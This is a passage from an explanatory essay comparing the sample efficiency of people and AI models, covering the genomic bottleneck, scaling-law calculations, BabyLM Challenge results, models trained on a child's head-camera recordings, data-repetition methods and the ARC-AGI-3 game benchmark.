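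Most of those bits contain almost nothing new. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, gives the example of sitting in a room and staring at a screen, and thinks an image usually contains a few hundred or a few thousand tokens of information. Patel estimates that all of a person's senses supply tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, whereas the LessWrong post suggests that they may supply as many as a leading model's whole training set. To supply 33 trillion tokens in 18 years, the senses would have to deliver 87,000 every waking second, equivalent to nearly ninety unrelated pictures of a thousand tokens each. Patel's range seems more plausible, and it reduces the ratio from 127,000 to somewhere between a hundred and a few thousand.

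People who lack a sense are a better test than byte counts of whether sensory data explains how children learn from so few words. In a comment on the post, Byrnes guesses that more than 99 percent of the data reaching the brain is visual. Yet people born blind, and people who are both deaf and blind, are about as intelligent as anyone else, except at tasks that need the missing sense. If children needed all that visual data to make up for hearing so few words, blindness should severely impair learning in general. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words.

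The senses could still be essential, since a blind child may learn much the same lessons about objects and space by hearing, touching things and moving around. But touch and hearing provide far less data than sight, so the quantity of sensory data can't be the explanation. Byrnes also points out that a fair count would have to include the pictures that leading models train on.

### What evolution supplies

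A language model starts from random weights, while a baby starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Perhaps pretraining takes so much text because it has to substitute for that evolution as well as for a childhood.

But evolution can pass on information only through the genome, which is small. It has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, so each letter takes 2 bits and the whole genome fits in 0.75 gigabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes allows a full byte for each letter.) V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion weights would take up 800 gigabytes even at 4 bits each.

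A wiring plan for the brain would be bigger still. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, so specifying which one a synapse connects to takes about 37 bits. Listing 10¹⁴ synapses would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. The genome has no room for a list of connections, let alone much specific knowledge of the world, so it must contain compact rules for growing a brain. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). He nevertheless thought that these rules explain most of what animals do and prepare them to learn the rest quickly.

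The genome's size limits how many facts it can hold, but is a poor guide to how much experience it can save a person from needing. For example, one line of code can make an image classifier treat an object the same way wherever it appears in a picture, so the classifier doesn't have to learn to recognize the object separately in every position. Evolution may have produced many such shortcuts. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, a guest on Patel's podcast, thinks its most important innovation was a set of built-in goals that steer what the brain learns.

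Some experimental evidence supports the idea that a head start needn't contain any facts. The LessWrong post describes work by Lee and colleagues (2026), who first trained a network on 160 million tokens of patterns generated by simple random rules. The network then learned from ordinary data 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one that started from scratch. It also beat a network that had first trained on ten times as many tokens of web text. These gains are tiny compared with a factor of 127,000.

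Patel has a second reply, which I find is harder to answer with evolution.

Pretraining does not seem to replace both evolution and childhood, because a pretrained model still picks up new skills less easily than a graduate does. For each skill, developers hire hundreds of experts and have the model attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times. The flagship model in *K2-Horizon* was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then trained on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. A late stage of training on demonstrations used 330 billion more tokens, equal to about 1,300 childhoods of language. Models learn quickly in context, so the difficulty is mainly in getting lessons into the weights.

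### What the extra text buys

A model that has read 127,000 times as much as a person has also learned more. Gwern thinks that even a mediocre model from 2024 knew about a far wider range of things than anyone alive. The training text for *K2-Horizon* includes web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and many languages. Someone who learns English and a trade has learned less than this, so the ratio of totals overstates how much more data a model needs to learn the same things.

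It would be fairer to compare the data that people and models need for one shared achievement, such as grammar. *Reading Without a Reader* reports that Pythia-160M, a small open model, could pick the grammatical sentence from two similar ones 74 percent of the time after training on about 300 billion tokens. Guessing would give 50 percent. Counted in words, that training text is about 2,300 times the 100 million words that a child gets by 13. But the model may not have needed all of it. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) mentions a specially tuned model that did well on a purpose-built test after only 5 million tokens of speech to children.

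Similarly, DeepSeek chose to use 33 trillion tokens, which could be much more than it needed. According to the LessWrong post, going over the same text up to four times works almost as well as using the same amount of new text. The post also says that Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write new documents related to those it already had. This gave up to about 60 percent of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have brought.

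Finally, language models use some of their data to become better than people at predicting the next token, which isn't necessary for holding a conversation. Gwern notes that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to have been better than people at this, although it was much worse at almost everything else.

### What the scaling law allows

The brain has about 100 trillion synapses. The open language model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights (Kimi, 2026), about 36 times fewer. Larger models learn more from each token, so perhaps people need less data simply because their networks are bigger.

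Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted an equation to over 400 training runs that makes it possible to estimate how much size could help:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. A loss of 2 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of e⁻², or about 14 percent. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The constants A and B set how much having limited weights and limited training data adds to the loss, and the exponents a and b set how quickly those additions shrink as N and D grow.

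Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the original constants fitted it poorly. Their corrected values are E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. Hoffmann's team had trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the corrected equation gives

L = 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 1.97

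If N grows without limit, the middle term disappears. The last term can then rise from 0.075 to about 0.157 with no change in the loss, and it reaches that value at 188 billion tokens. An infinitely large network would thus match Chinchilla's loss with 7.4 times less text. A network with 10¹⁴ weights would need 211 billion tokens, so it would achieve most of that reduction.

The same calculation works for any compute-optimal model, meaning one that reaches the lowest loss possible for its training computation. That computation is roughly proportional to N × D. At the best split, a small percentage increase in either N or D must reduce the loss equally, which requires

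a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ

The middle term is therefore b/a times the last one. Removing it lets the last term grow by a factor of 1 + b/a, so D can fall by a factor of (1 + b/a)^(1/b). That factor is 8.5 with Hoffmann's exponents, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, and 7.1 with the corrected ones. Patel gets a factor of about ten from the same argument and concludes that size can't explain the gap.

His conclusion holds, but the saving in text can be larger for current models, because developers often train a smaller network on extra text to make it cheaper to run. V4-Pro uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for any one token. Under the corrected equation, a vast network would match V4-Pro with 77 times less text if N is 49 billion, or about 8 times less if N is 1.6 trillion. It would still need between 1,600 and 15,500 childhoods of language.

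These calculations apply the equation far beyond the evidence for it. Hoffmann's models had between 70 million and about 16 billion weights, so a brain-sized network would be about 6,000 times larger than the largest of them. They were trained on at least 5 billion tokens, about twenty times as many as a person encounters. The equation also assumes that the effects of size and data add up, which suited ordinary training runs but may not hold for a huge network trained on little data. The gains that Kim and colleagues got from penalising large weights suggest that the equation's constants also depend on the training method. Nobody knows how many weights are equivalent to one synapse.

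Some evidence also suggests that children don't follow this kind of curve. Under the equation, each doubling of the data cuts the data term by the same share, about 22 percent. Frank analysed vocabulary reports from the parents of 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. If children simply accumulated evidence for each word, the odds that a child says a given word would rise in proportion to age. In Frank's best model, they rise with age to a power between 10.6 and 13.3. At a power of 11, going from 20 to 24 months multiplies the odds by more than seven, whereas steady accumulation would multiply them by 1.2. Small language models that he trained on speech to children showed no such acceleration. The children's advantage may come partly from maturing memory and speech, and partly from using the words they know to work out new ones.

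### Whether something is missing

Patel takes results like these to mean that people are on a different scaling curve, for reasons nobody has explained. He thinks models have improved in recent years mostly because developers widened and improved their data, and that the models may have become little better at learning from it. He cites an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. By collecting a model's answers, a rival can copy its data but not the tricks used to train it. This evidence is suggestive at best, since research ideas also spread through papers and people changing jobs.

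The LessWrong post accepts that there is a gap but denies that it points to a major undiscovered ingredient. It attributes the most extreme ratios to comparing experienced people with untrained networks, and much of the rest to text being easy to obtain and models being small. Self-driving cars are its best example. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with the company's software, which is many lifetimes' worth of driving. But the car's computer has only 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion weights at 4 bits each. The driver has thousands of times as many synapses, so the network may need a great many miles to make up for its small size.

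According to the post, language models lack one useful method, learning a model of the world and practising inside it. Developers already do this for games and driving. It gets more out of each real event but requires extra computation, and the post predicts that most other improvements in sample efficiency will too. It also acknowledges that machines might remain a hundred times less data-efficient than people indefinitely.

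Byrnes objects that the gap remains even in a fair comparison. He says no existing algorithm can spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one could, he argues, a company would have used it, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla do. The post's author replied by giving a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, though nobody has run that experiment. Byrnes also doubts that imagined practice should be excluded when counting experience. A machine that rehearses a million times in its own simulation has still rehearsed a million times, whereas a person who is daydreaming isn't taking in much else.

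Gwern suspects that language models need a different way of training to learn as people do. People remember little of what they read but generalise well, and language models do the reverse. Gwern thinks this is because ordinary training settles too early on a solution full of memorised text and shortcuts. Small networks sometimes escape from such solutions, an effect researchers call grokking. A network learning arithmetic first memorises all its practice problems and fails on new ones. If training continues long enough, it may begin to get the new ones right because it has found the general rule.

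To produce this in a language model, Gwern proposes training a network with more than 10 trillion weights, and possibly more than 100 trillion, on only about 100 million highly varied words. The size of the weight changes would repeatedly rise and fall during training, so that large changes push the network out of memorised solutions and small ones let it settle into better ones. Gwern expects such a network to appear to be failing for most of its training and to remember few facts even afterwards.

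The amount of computation would be feasible. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so one pass through 130 million tokens with 10¹⁴ weights would take 7.8 × 10²² FLOP. A thousand passes would take about a twelfth of the computation that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-6 Astra. The time training takes could be a bigger problem, because the steps have to happen in order, so adding chips wouldn't speed them up much.

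The corrected scaling law predicts a loss of about 4.1 after a single pass through the text, so the network would typically give the right token a probability below 2 percent. Repeating the text should lower the loss, but if the finished network came close to Chinchilla's loss of 1.97, the law would have failed at the sizes where Patel relies on it. Gwern knows of essentially no research on language models this large. He suggests starting with arithmetic, where a small network could show whether the method improves results on the hardest problems.

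## Experiments that train models on a child's amount of data

Nobody has built a network of the size Gwern proposes, but researchers have trained many smaller ones on similar amounts of text. A large share were entries in the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest whose organisers want better training methods and models that help scientists study how children learn language. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports just over 30 submissions to the first round, in 2023. By September 2026, the two English leaderboards listed 182 entries.

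### The BabyLM Challenge

The contest's Strict track allows up to 100 million words of text, and its Strict-Small track allows 10 million. If a person hears 200 million words by 18, the larger limit is about nine years' worth and the smaller about eleven months' worth. Since 2025, entrants may go through their text no more than ten times. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that the rules cap the number of passes because children don't relive the same experience dozens or hundreds of times, and because extra passes had helped earlier entries, which favoured teams with more computers. The rules still set no limit on FLOP, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out, so an entrant can use a bigger network or a more elaborate method.

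The organisers supply a collection of 100 million words of text, though entrants can put together their own. It includes 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles, and 15 million from the simplified English edition of Wikipedia. The rest comes from conversation. The collection matches the amount of language a child hears better than the type, since few toddlers hear encyclopedia articles.

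The main grammar test, BLiMP, presents pairs such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. EWoK tests whether the context changes which statement the model rates as more plausible. COMPS tests whether the model applies the properties of a category to a newly named animal in it, and GlobalPIQA covers everyday physical actions. In Entity Tracking, someone moves objects between boxes and the model has to identify what a box now contains. (Super)GLUE tests language understanding after extra training on each task.

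The table shows the 2026 scores of a standard model, built like GPT-2, at both sizes. They come from *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) and *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026). The second paper's own best model ranked sixth of 55 on the Strict track.

| Test | Score from guessing | Standard model, 10 million words | Standard model, 100 million words | Brasoveanu and colleagues, 100 million words |
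|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 50 | 65.2 | 74.7 | 79.5 |
| EWoK | 50 | 50.6 | 54.4 | 59.5 |
| COMPS | 50 | 51.8 | 55.9 | 59.2 |
| Entity Tracking | 20 | 19.1 | 16.9 | 20.9 |
| GlobalPIQA | 37.5 | 35.1 | 36.6 | 36.2 |
| (Super)GLUE | varies | 63.8 | 67.8 | 71.4 |

These models learn a good deal of grammar, a little about the world and almost nothing about keeping track of changes. The EWoK score of 59.5 was the highest on the Strict leaderboard at the time. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the poor tracking. If a character in a story moves a key from a drawer to a box, a model can still predict most sentences about keys from the familiar association between keys and drawers. Nearby words are usually enough to make the prediction, so the network gains little during training from using what happened earlier.

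The grammar results extend to other languages. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) lists the best scores on the leaderboard in May as 80.75 percent for English, 81.70 percent for Dutch and 78.60 percent for Chinese. The Dutch and Chinese models were each trained on 50 million words, and each language had a separate test of the same type. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) found that models from the 2024 contest had learned a wide range of grammatical constructions, including hard ones.

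### What the better entries changed

Brasoveanu and colleagues altered the part of the network that passes information between words. This part normally passes on features of an earlier word, but in their version some of it passes on how two words relate, along with a label for the earlier one. They were partly inspired by an experiment in which seven-month-olds heard syllables in a pattern such as ABA and recognised the pattern in new syllables. In a controlled comparison on 10 million words, the best model with this design scored 70.7 on BLiMP, compared with 68.2 for the best standard model. The design can't account for all of the gain in the table, because their Strict model also has three times as many weights as the standard one and uses a different training recipe.

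A better method can replace a lot of text, at least for grammar. The standard model gains 9.5 points on BLiMP when its training text grows from 10 million to 100 million words. Brasoveanu and colleagues' strongest 10-million-word entry scored 7.1 points higher than the standard model trained on the same amount of text, about three quarters of that gain.

On 8 September 2026, the highest overall score on the Strict-Small track was 42.25, compared with 37.38 for the standard model. The score averages nine measures, including how well the model's predictions match human reading times, so it isn't a percentage of language learned. Yang and colleagues' autonomous AI research system, Qiushi Engine, developed the top-scoring model. The system rewrote passages more compactly to make room for other material. Later it hid more nearby clues so that the model had to use information from further back.

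Progress from year to year has been uneven. In 2025, the model that won the prize for accuracy on the Strict track learned by restoring text with many words hidden. It averaged 58.4, while a version of the 2024 winner that the organisers entered as a baseline reached 63.0. The Strict-Small winner hid the words that were hardest for it to predict and scored 58.3, one point above the best baseline. Changes like these to the network or its training task helped more than ordering the text from easy to hard, a popular approach.

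### How the models compare with people

Some of the 2025 entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights that had trained on trillions of tokens, but they fell short of both Llama and people on (Super)GLUE. One entrant tested whether models notice when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, such as being truthful and relevant. All the models did worse than children, and they were worst at judging whether someone had said too much or too little.

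Charpentier and colleagues had hoped to give the (Super)GLUE tasks to the models as prompts, without extra training, but found that models trained on so little text can't reliably learn in context, a shortcoming that matters more for learning than the previous one. They cite evidence that the internal circuits for in-context learning form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is 10 to 19 times what a person hears by adulthood. Some of the extra text therefore seems to give models the ability to learn quickly. A different training method might produce that ability with less text, which the organisers consider a promising goal.

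A child also talks and gets answers. The 2025 contest had a track in which a larger model could respond to what the learner wrote. The winner wrote endings for stories, and a Llama model scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. With fewer than a million words of this interaction, the winner gained about as much as a model trained on 100 million, especially in telling coherent stories and tracking objects. But its average accuracy was 54.4, below the best text-only models, so feedback didn't replace ordinary text. The Llama model had also trained on far more words than any child hears, and its scores may have passed on some of what it had learned from them. The BabyLM rules for 2026 allow such feedback in both English tracks.

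### Learning from one child's recordings

Some researchers have tried to get closer to a child's actual experience with SAYCam, a set of recordings from head cameras worn by three children between the ages of 6 and 32 months. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 61 hours of video and transcribed speech from one of the children, recorded between the ages of 6 and 25 months. A child awake for 12 hours a day would have about 7,000 waking hours in that time, so the recordings cover less than one percent of them.

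The model is a fairly generic network that turns each video frame into one list of numbers and each utterance into another. Training makes the two lists more alike when the frame and the utterance occurred together, and less alike when they didn't. If "ball" often accompanies frames containing a ball, the word and the object end up with similar lists, even though nobody has labeled the balls or marked where they are in the frames.

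The researchers tested the model by giving it a word and four pictures from the child's world, and checking which picture it matched most closely to the word. It chose correctly about 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by guessing. A network trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet scored only slightly higher. When the pictures showed unfamiliar examples of objects on plain backgrounds, the model's score fell to about 35 percent. Anna Mao, writing for the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, also notes that the model struggled to name objects in unfamiliar scenes.

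The model learned much less than a two-year-old knows. The test covered names of visible things, such as "ball" and "stairs", and the model couldn't hold a conversation. It also received written transcripts, whereas a child has to find the words in a stream of sound.

A follow-up, *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input* (2025), used automatic transcription to get seven times as much training data, covering all three children. Networks trained on each child's recordings learned to match words with objects, so the original result wasn't specific to one child. For *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2024), Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake, who also worked on the first study, trained networks on about 200 hours of one child's video, without speech. On a range of visual tests, the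 best networks reached 70 percent of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs.

Newer work tries to learn more from the same type of recording. Adults often mention a thing before or after it appears, and many other objects may be in view. *Objects Before Words* (Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a program that first picks out objects and follows them for a short time around each utterance, then compares the words with all the objects it found. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) instead trains its video network to cope with missing patches that match the eyes' blind spots in size and position.

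These experiments put a lower bound on what can be learned from a child's experience. If a generic network can learn to recognise balls from 61 hours of video, the information must be in the video, and a learner doesn't need inborn knowledge of balls to extract it. This doesn't show that children learn the same way. A network's failure is harder to interpret, because the child also had the 99 percent of the day that wasn't filmed and could pick up the ball, point at it or ask for it. The content of the video also depends on where the child chose to look, and nobody has yet tested how well a network would do if it had to make those choices itself.

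### Using computation to save text

The simplest way to make up for limited data with more computation is to keep repeating the text, but BabyLM allows only ten passes. That limit may be partly why Charpentier and colleagues found no strong link between FLOP and scores in the two text-only tracks in 2025. Other researchers train without the limit, usually on ordinary web text.

Repetition alone stops helping once the network starts to memorise accidents of the text. The three techniques that Kim's team added to it put the extra computation to better use in different ways:

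- **Regularisation**, usually in the form of weight decay, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A weight that helps with only one sentence fades away, but one that helps with many keeps getting pushed back up.
- **Ensembling**, or averaging the predictions of separate networks, helps because each network tends to pick up somewhat different patterns, and some of their mistakes cancel out.
- **Distillation**, or training a new network to imitate an existing one or a whole ensemble, gives a finished model that is cheaper to run than the ensemble.

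Kim and colleagues extrapolated the 5.17-fold reduction in text, but they also measured reductions with networks they trained. One network with 1.4 billion weights and strong weight decay needed 2.09 times less text than their standard recipe, and an ensemble of five needed 3.75 times less.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) took repetition much further in *q0*, training networks with 1.8 billion weights on 100 million tokens. As in Gwern's proposal, the size of the weight changes rises and falls repeatedly, here once every two passes through the data. The program saves a copy of the network at the end of each cycle, and after a few cycles it trains each new copy partly to imitate the one before. Finally, it combines the copies, giving more influence to those that most improve the combined predictions on text kept out of training.

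| Experiment | Method | Comparison | Saving in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 200 million tokens | One network with strong weight decay | Best standard recipe, with repetition | 2.09 times |
| Kim and colleagues, 200 million tokens | Five networks | Best standard recipe, with repetition | 3.75 times |
| Mandal and colleagues, 100 million tokens | Eight separate networks, 256 passes in total | Single pass | about 10 times |
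| Mandal and colleagues, 100 million tokens | q0, 256 passes in total | Single pass | about 12 times |
| Mandal and colleagues, 100 million tokens | q0, 960 passes in total | Single pass | about 12.9 times |

The two groups' savings aren't directly comparable. Kim's team compared its methods with a recipe that already repeated the text as often as was useful. Mandal's team entered a contest whose baseline makes only one pass through the text, according to Q Labs, the company that runs it, so its larger figures include the benefit of ordinary repetition. The better predictions carried over to other tests. On three sets of simple questions, mostly about science and everyday physics, the largest q0 run averaged 66.0 percent. Mandal and colleagues estimate that the baseline would need 16 times as much text to match that score.

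Data savings can also be large for a model that has already been trained. Kim's team took a Llama model with 3 billion weights and trained it further on mathematical text. The usual recipe raised its average on three mathematics tests from 24.3 to 30.6 percent with 4 billion tokens, and to 39.2 percent with 73 billion. Repeating the 4 billion tokens in smaller batches and combining eight networks gave 40.6 percent. The team calls this a 17.5-fold saving. Part of the saving came from fixing a wasteful recipe, since a single network reached 35.8 percent with only smaller batches and repetition.

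*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) likewise finds that training on repeated text works better with smaller batches, so that fewer examples contribute to each change in the weights. It also cuts and joins the documents differently on every pass, so the network doesn't train on exactly the same sequences again. This recutting makes more repetitions worthwhile and adds almost no computation.

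### What the savings cost

At six operations per weight per token, the largest q0 run used

6 × 1.8 × 10⁹ weights × 10⁸ tokens × 960 passes ≈ 10²¹ FLOP

This estimate leaves out the extra work of imitating earlier copies. At the 16-bit speed and rental price used earlier, the estimated computation would cost about $2,000. A network of the same size could make one pass over 12.9 times as much text with 1/74 of the computation. A developer with plenty of text would probably choose a smaller network for a single pass, so using less text really took more than 74 times as much computation.

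Extra computation also brings diminishing returns. Going from 256 to 960 passes took 3.75 times the computation but raised the saving only from about 12 to 12.9. Better methods reduced the computation needed for the same result. q0 needed about 56 passes to match eight separately trained networks that had used 256 in total.

If developers could get the full 12.9-fold saving at any scale, DeepSeek would need 2.6 trillion tokens instead of 33 trillion, which is still almost 10,000 childhoods' worth of language. It is a big assumption that the saving would hold at that scale, although Kim and colleagues found it roughly steady between 200 million and 1.6 billion tokens.

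These experiments used far less computation than a child's brain probably does. A hundred million tokens is about 77 million words, or seven years of hearing language. By Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain performs 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP in that time, over 200 times as much as the largest q0 run. A developer could afford to rent that much computation for around $400,000. But the small gain from 256 to 960 passes suggests that more repetition would be a poor use of it, and that a much larger network or a different training method would be more likely to help.

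## Contests between people and machines in unfamiliar games

The networks in those experiments learned from text or video that someone else chose. In a game, a learner must gather its own experience by pressing a button, seeing what happens and deciding what to press next. This experience is also easy to count, so researchers have long used games to compare how quickly people and machines learn.

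### From weeks of play to two hours

In 2015, DeepMind published a program that learned to play 49 Atari games from the picture on the screen and the score. It learned each game separately, starting from random weights and playing for the equivalent of about 38 days. DeepMind compared it with a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. In 29 of the games, the program reached more than three quarters of the tester's score, after roughly 450 times as much play.

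OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team battle game Dota 2 in April 2019, gained about 45,000 years of playing experience in ten months by running many games at once. Someone who had played for eight hours a day since the game's release in 2013 would have had about two years. OpenAI estimated that the training took roughly 7 × 10²² FLOP. At Carlsmith's central figure, that person's brain would have performed about 6 × 10²² FLOP while playing. By this rough estimate, the machine used over 20,000 times as much experience as the person but about the same amount of computation.

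In 2021, a program called EfficientZero reached typical human scores on Atari games after only two hours of play. Its developers, at Tsinghua University and the University of California, Berkeley, tested it on 26 games, and its median result was slightly better than the human tester's. It started with random weights. As it played, it learned to predict the results of its moves, and it used these predictions to evaluate moves before making them. EfficientZero was still far behind people in some games, including Ms. Pac-Man.

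### What people bring to a new game

People rarely need two hours to work out how to play a simple game. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested how far this depends on what people already know. They asked 40 people to play a small game in which a robot has to reach a princess by climbing ladders and avoiding fire. The players had no instructions, and the only feedback came when they finished. They finished in just under a minute on average, using about 3,000 key inputs. Another 40 people played the same game with meaningless textures in place of the pictures, and needed two minutes and 6,500 inputs.

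The researchers then gave both versions to a learning algorithm that explores out of a kind of curiosity, getting an internal reward when it fails to predict what happens. It needed about four million inputs to finish either version, 1,300 times as many as people needed with the pictures. At the human players' pace, that would be about 22 hours of play, though MIT Technology Review put it at 37. A standard algorithm without the curiosity reward didn't come close to finishing even after ten million inputs, because nothing it did along the way earned points.

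To find out which kinds of knowledge matter most, Dubey and colleagues built a larger game with a key, a door, spikes and enemies, then made versions of it with different cues removed. The layout and the shortest route stayed the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

| Version of the larger game | Average time to finish (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
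| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks in place of pictures | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space disguised, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

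The pictures helped people guess the aim of the game. Nearly everyone who could see a key and a door went to the key first, but only 42 of the 120 people who saw plain blocks did so. General expectations mattered even more than knowing about keys and spikes. People relied most on the idea that anything that stands out is worth investigating, and next on the idea that things that look alike behave alike. Infants acquire these expectations in roughly the same order, starting with a basic notion of objects at about two months.

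With all the visual cues hidden, people moved almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, and many of those who stayed said they could finish only by memorising the game. The average time of 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty, because each session ended after 30 minutes and the people who quit would have taken longer.

The algorithm couldn't solve the larger game, so Dubey and colleagues removed the same cues from the small one to see whether the changes had simply made the picture more complicated. Hiding the meaning of objects, or the objects themselves, made no significant difference to the algorithm, but it needed nearly twice as many inputs when similar things no longer looked alike. Its network applied the same weights to every part of the picture, so its designers had in effect given it the human expectation that similar things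 look alike.

Prior knowledge therefore explains much of the human advantage, but I doubt that it explains all of it.

People were about eleven times slower without any visual cues, whereas the algorithm had needed 1,300 times as many inputs as people in an easier game. But even the slowest players knew how gravity and arrow keys work, and that games have goals. When Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could hardly finish the game themselves, though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

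Knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people walked straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden in the empty space around her. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 removes most of the familiar cues for both people and machines. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run contests in abstract reasoning, launched it in March 2026 with 135 new games. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions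 don't help.

The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and they avoid conventions such as green for "go". They do assume some basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and can collide. The designers treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim. A model gets only a short prompt to play the game and win. In one game, the player must turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a pattern in the corner of the screen. The first level of each game is easy and introduces the basic action, while later levels combine several things the player has learned.

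ARC Prize tested the games on nearly 500 members of the public in San Francisco. They came for 90 minutes, attempted about nine games each and saw each game only once. A successful attempt typically took eight minutes. The foundation describes the games as 100 percent solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the ten or so people who tried each game finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. People succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten players finished the game called r11l, but only two of twelve finished sp80.

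### How the scoring works

The test counts how many actions a player needs to complete each level on first seeing it. The score for a level is

(human baseline ÷ machine's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and a model takes 100, the formula gives a score of (10/100)² = 1 percent. A model that takes twice the baseline scores 25 percent. In official runs, the test stops a model once it has used five times the human median number of actions, so the lowest score for a completed level is about 4 percent, and the model that needed 100 actions would score zero.

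Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. A model that matches the baseline on the first two levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2)/15 = 20 percent for the game. A model that beats the baseline on a level can earn up to 115 percent for it, which helps make up for slower levels, so a perfect total doesn't require beating the baseline on every level. The score for each game is capped at 100 percent.

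At launch, ARC Prize set the human baseline at the number of actions that the second-best player used on each level. In April, the foundation switched to the median player, partly because a single lucky choice early in a level could decide who came second. In a paper later that month, it called this the "upper-median" player, a distinction that matters only when the number of players is even. If four people completed a level, for example, the baseline is the third-best. The launch scores use the stricter second-best rule, while the results for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra use the median. ARC Prize estimated that the switch and the new 115 percent allowance together raised scores by half a percentage point.

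The median covers only people who completed the level. Only two people completed the last level of sp80, so the "median person" there is better at the game than most who tried it. This is also why people can set the standard for 100 percent and still score much less on average. OpenAI estimated from the game records that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

### Why the first models failed

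At the launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 percent, the best of four leading models. A small network had won a 2025 preview contest, which used different games, with a score of 12.58 percent. It won by learning which actions changed the picture and trying many of them.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of two newer models, which had scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent. ARC Prize used AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, then checked the findings by hand. The models often identified what a single action did without working out what it was for. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth move that one button turned the container and by its sixth that another dipped it, but it never combined the two into a plan for copying the pattern.

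The models also mistook new games for familiar ones, which is much the same mistake as heading straight for the princess. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, the arcade game in which a ball knocks out bricks, and wasted its moves testing that idea.

Completing one level didn't always help with the next. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions using the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The level was lenient enough for this to work. On the second level, which required pushing objects and matching shapes, the model kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

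### What the harness changes

The harness may have caused some of these failures. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had access to its past moves and the brief notes written with them, but without the reasoning behind them it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold at most 42 grids.

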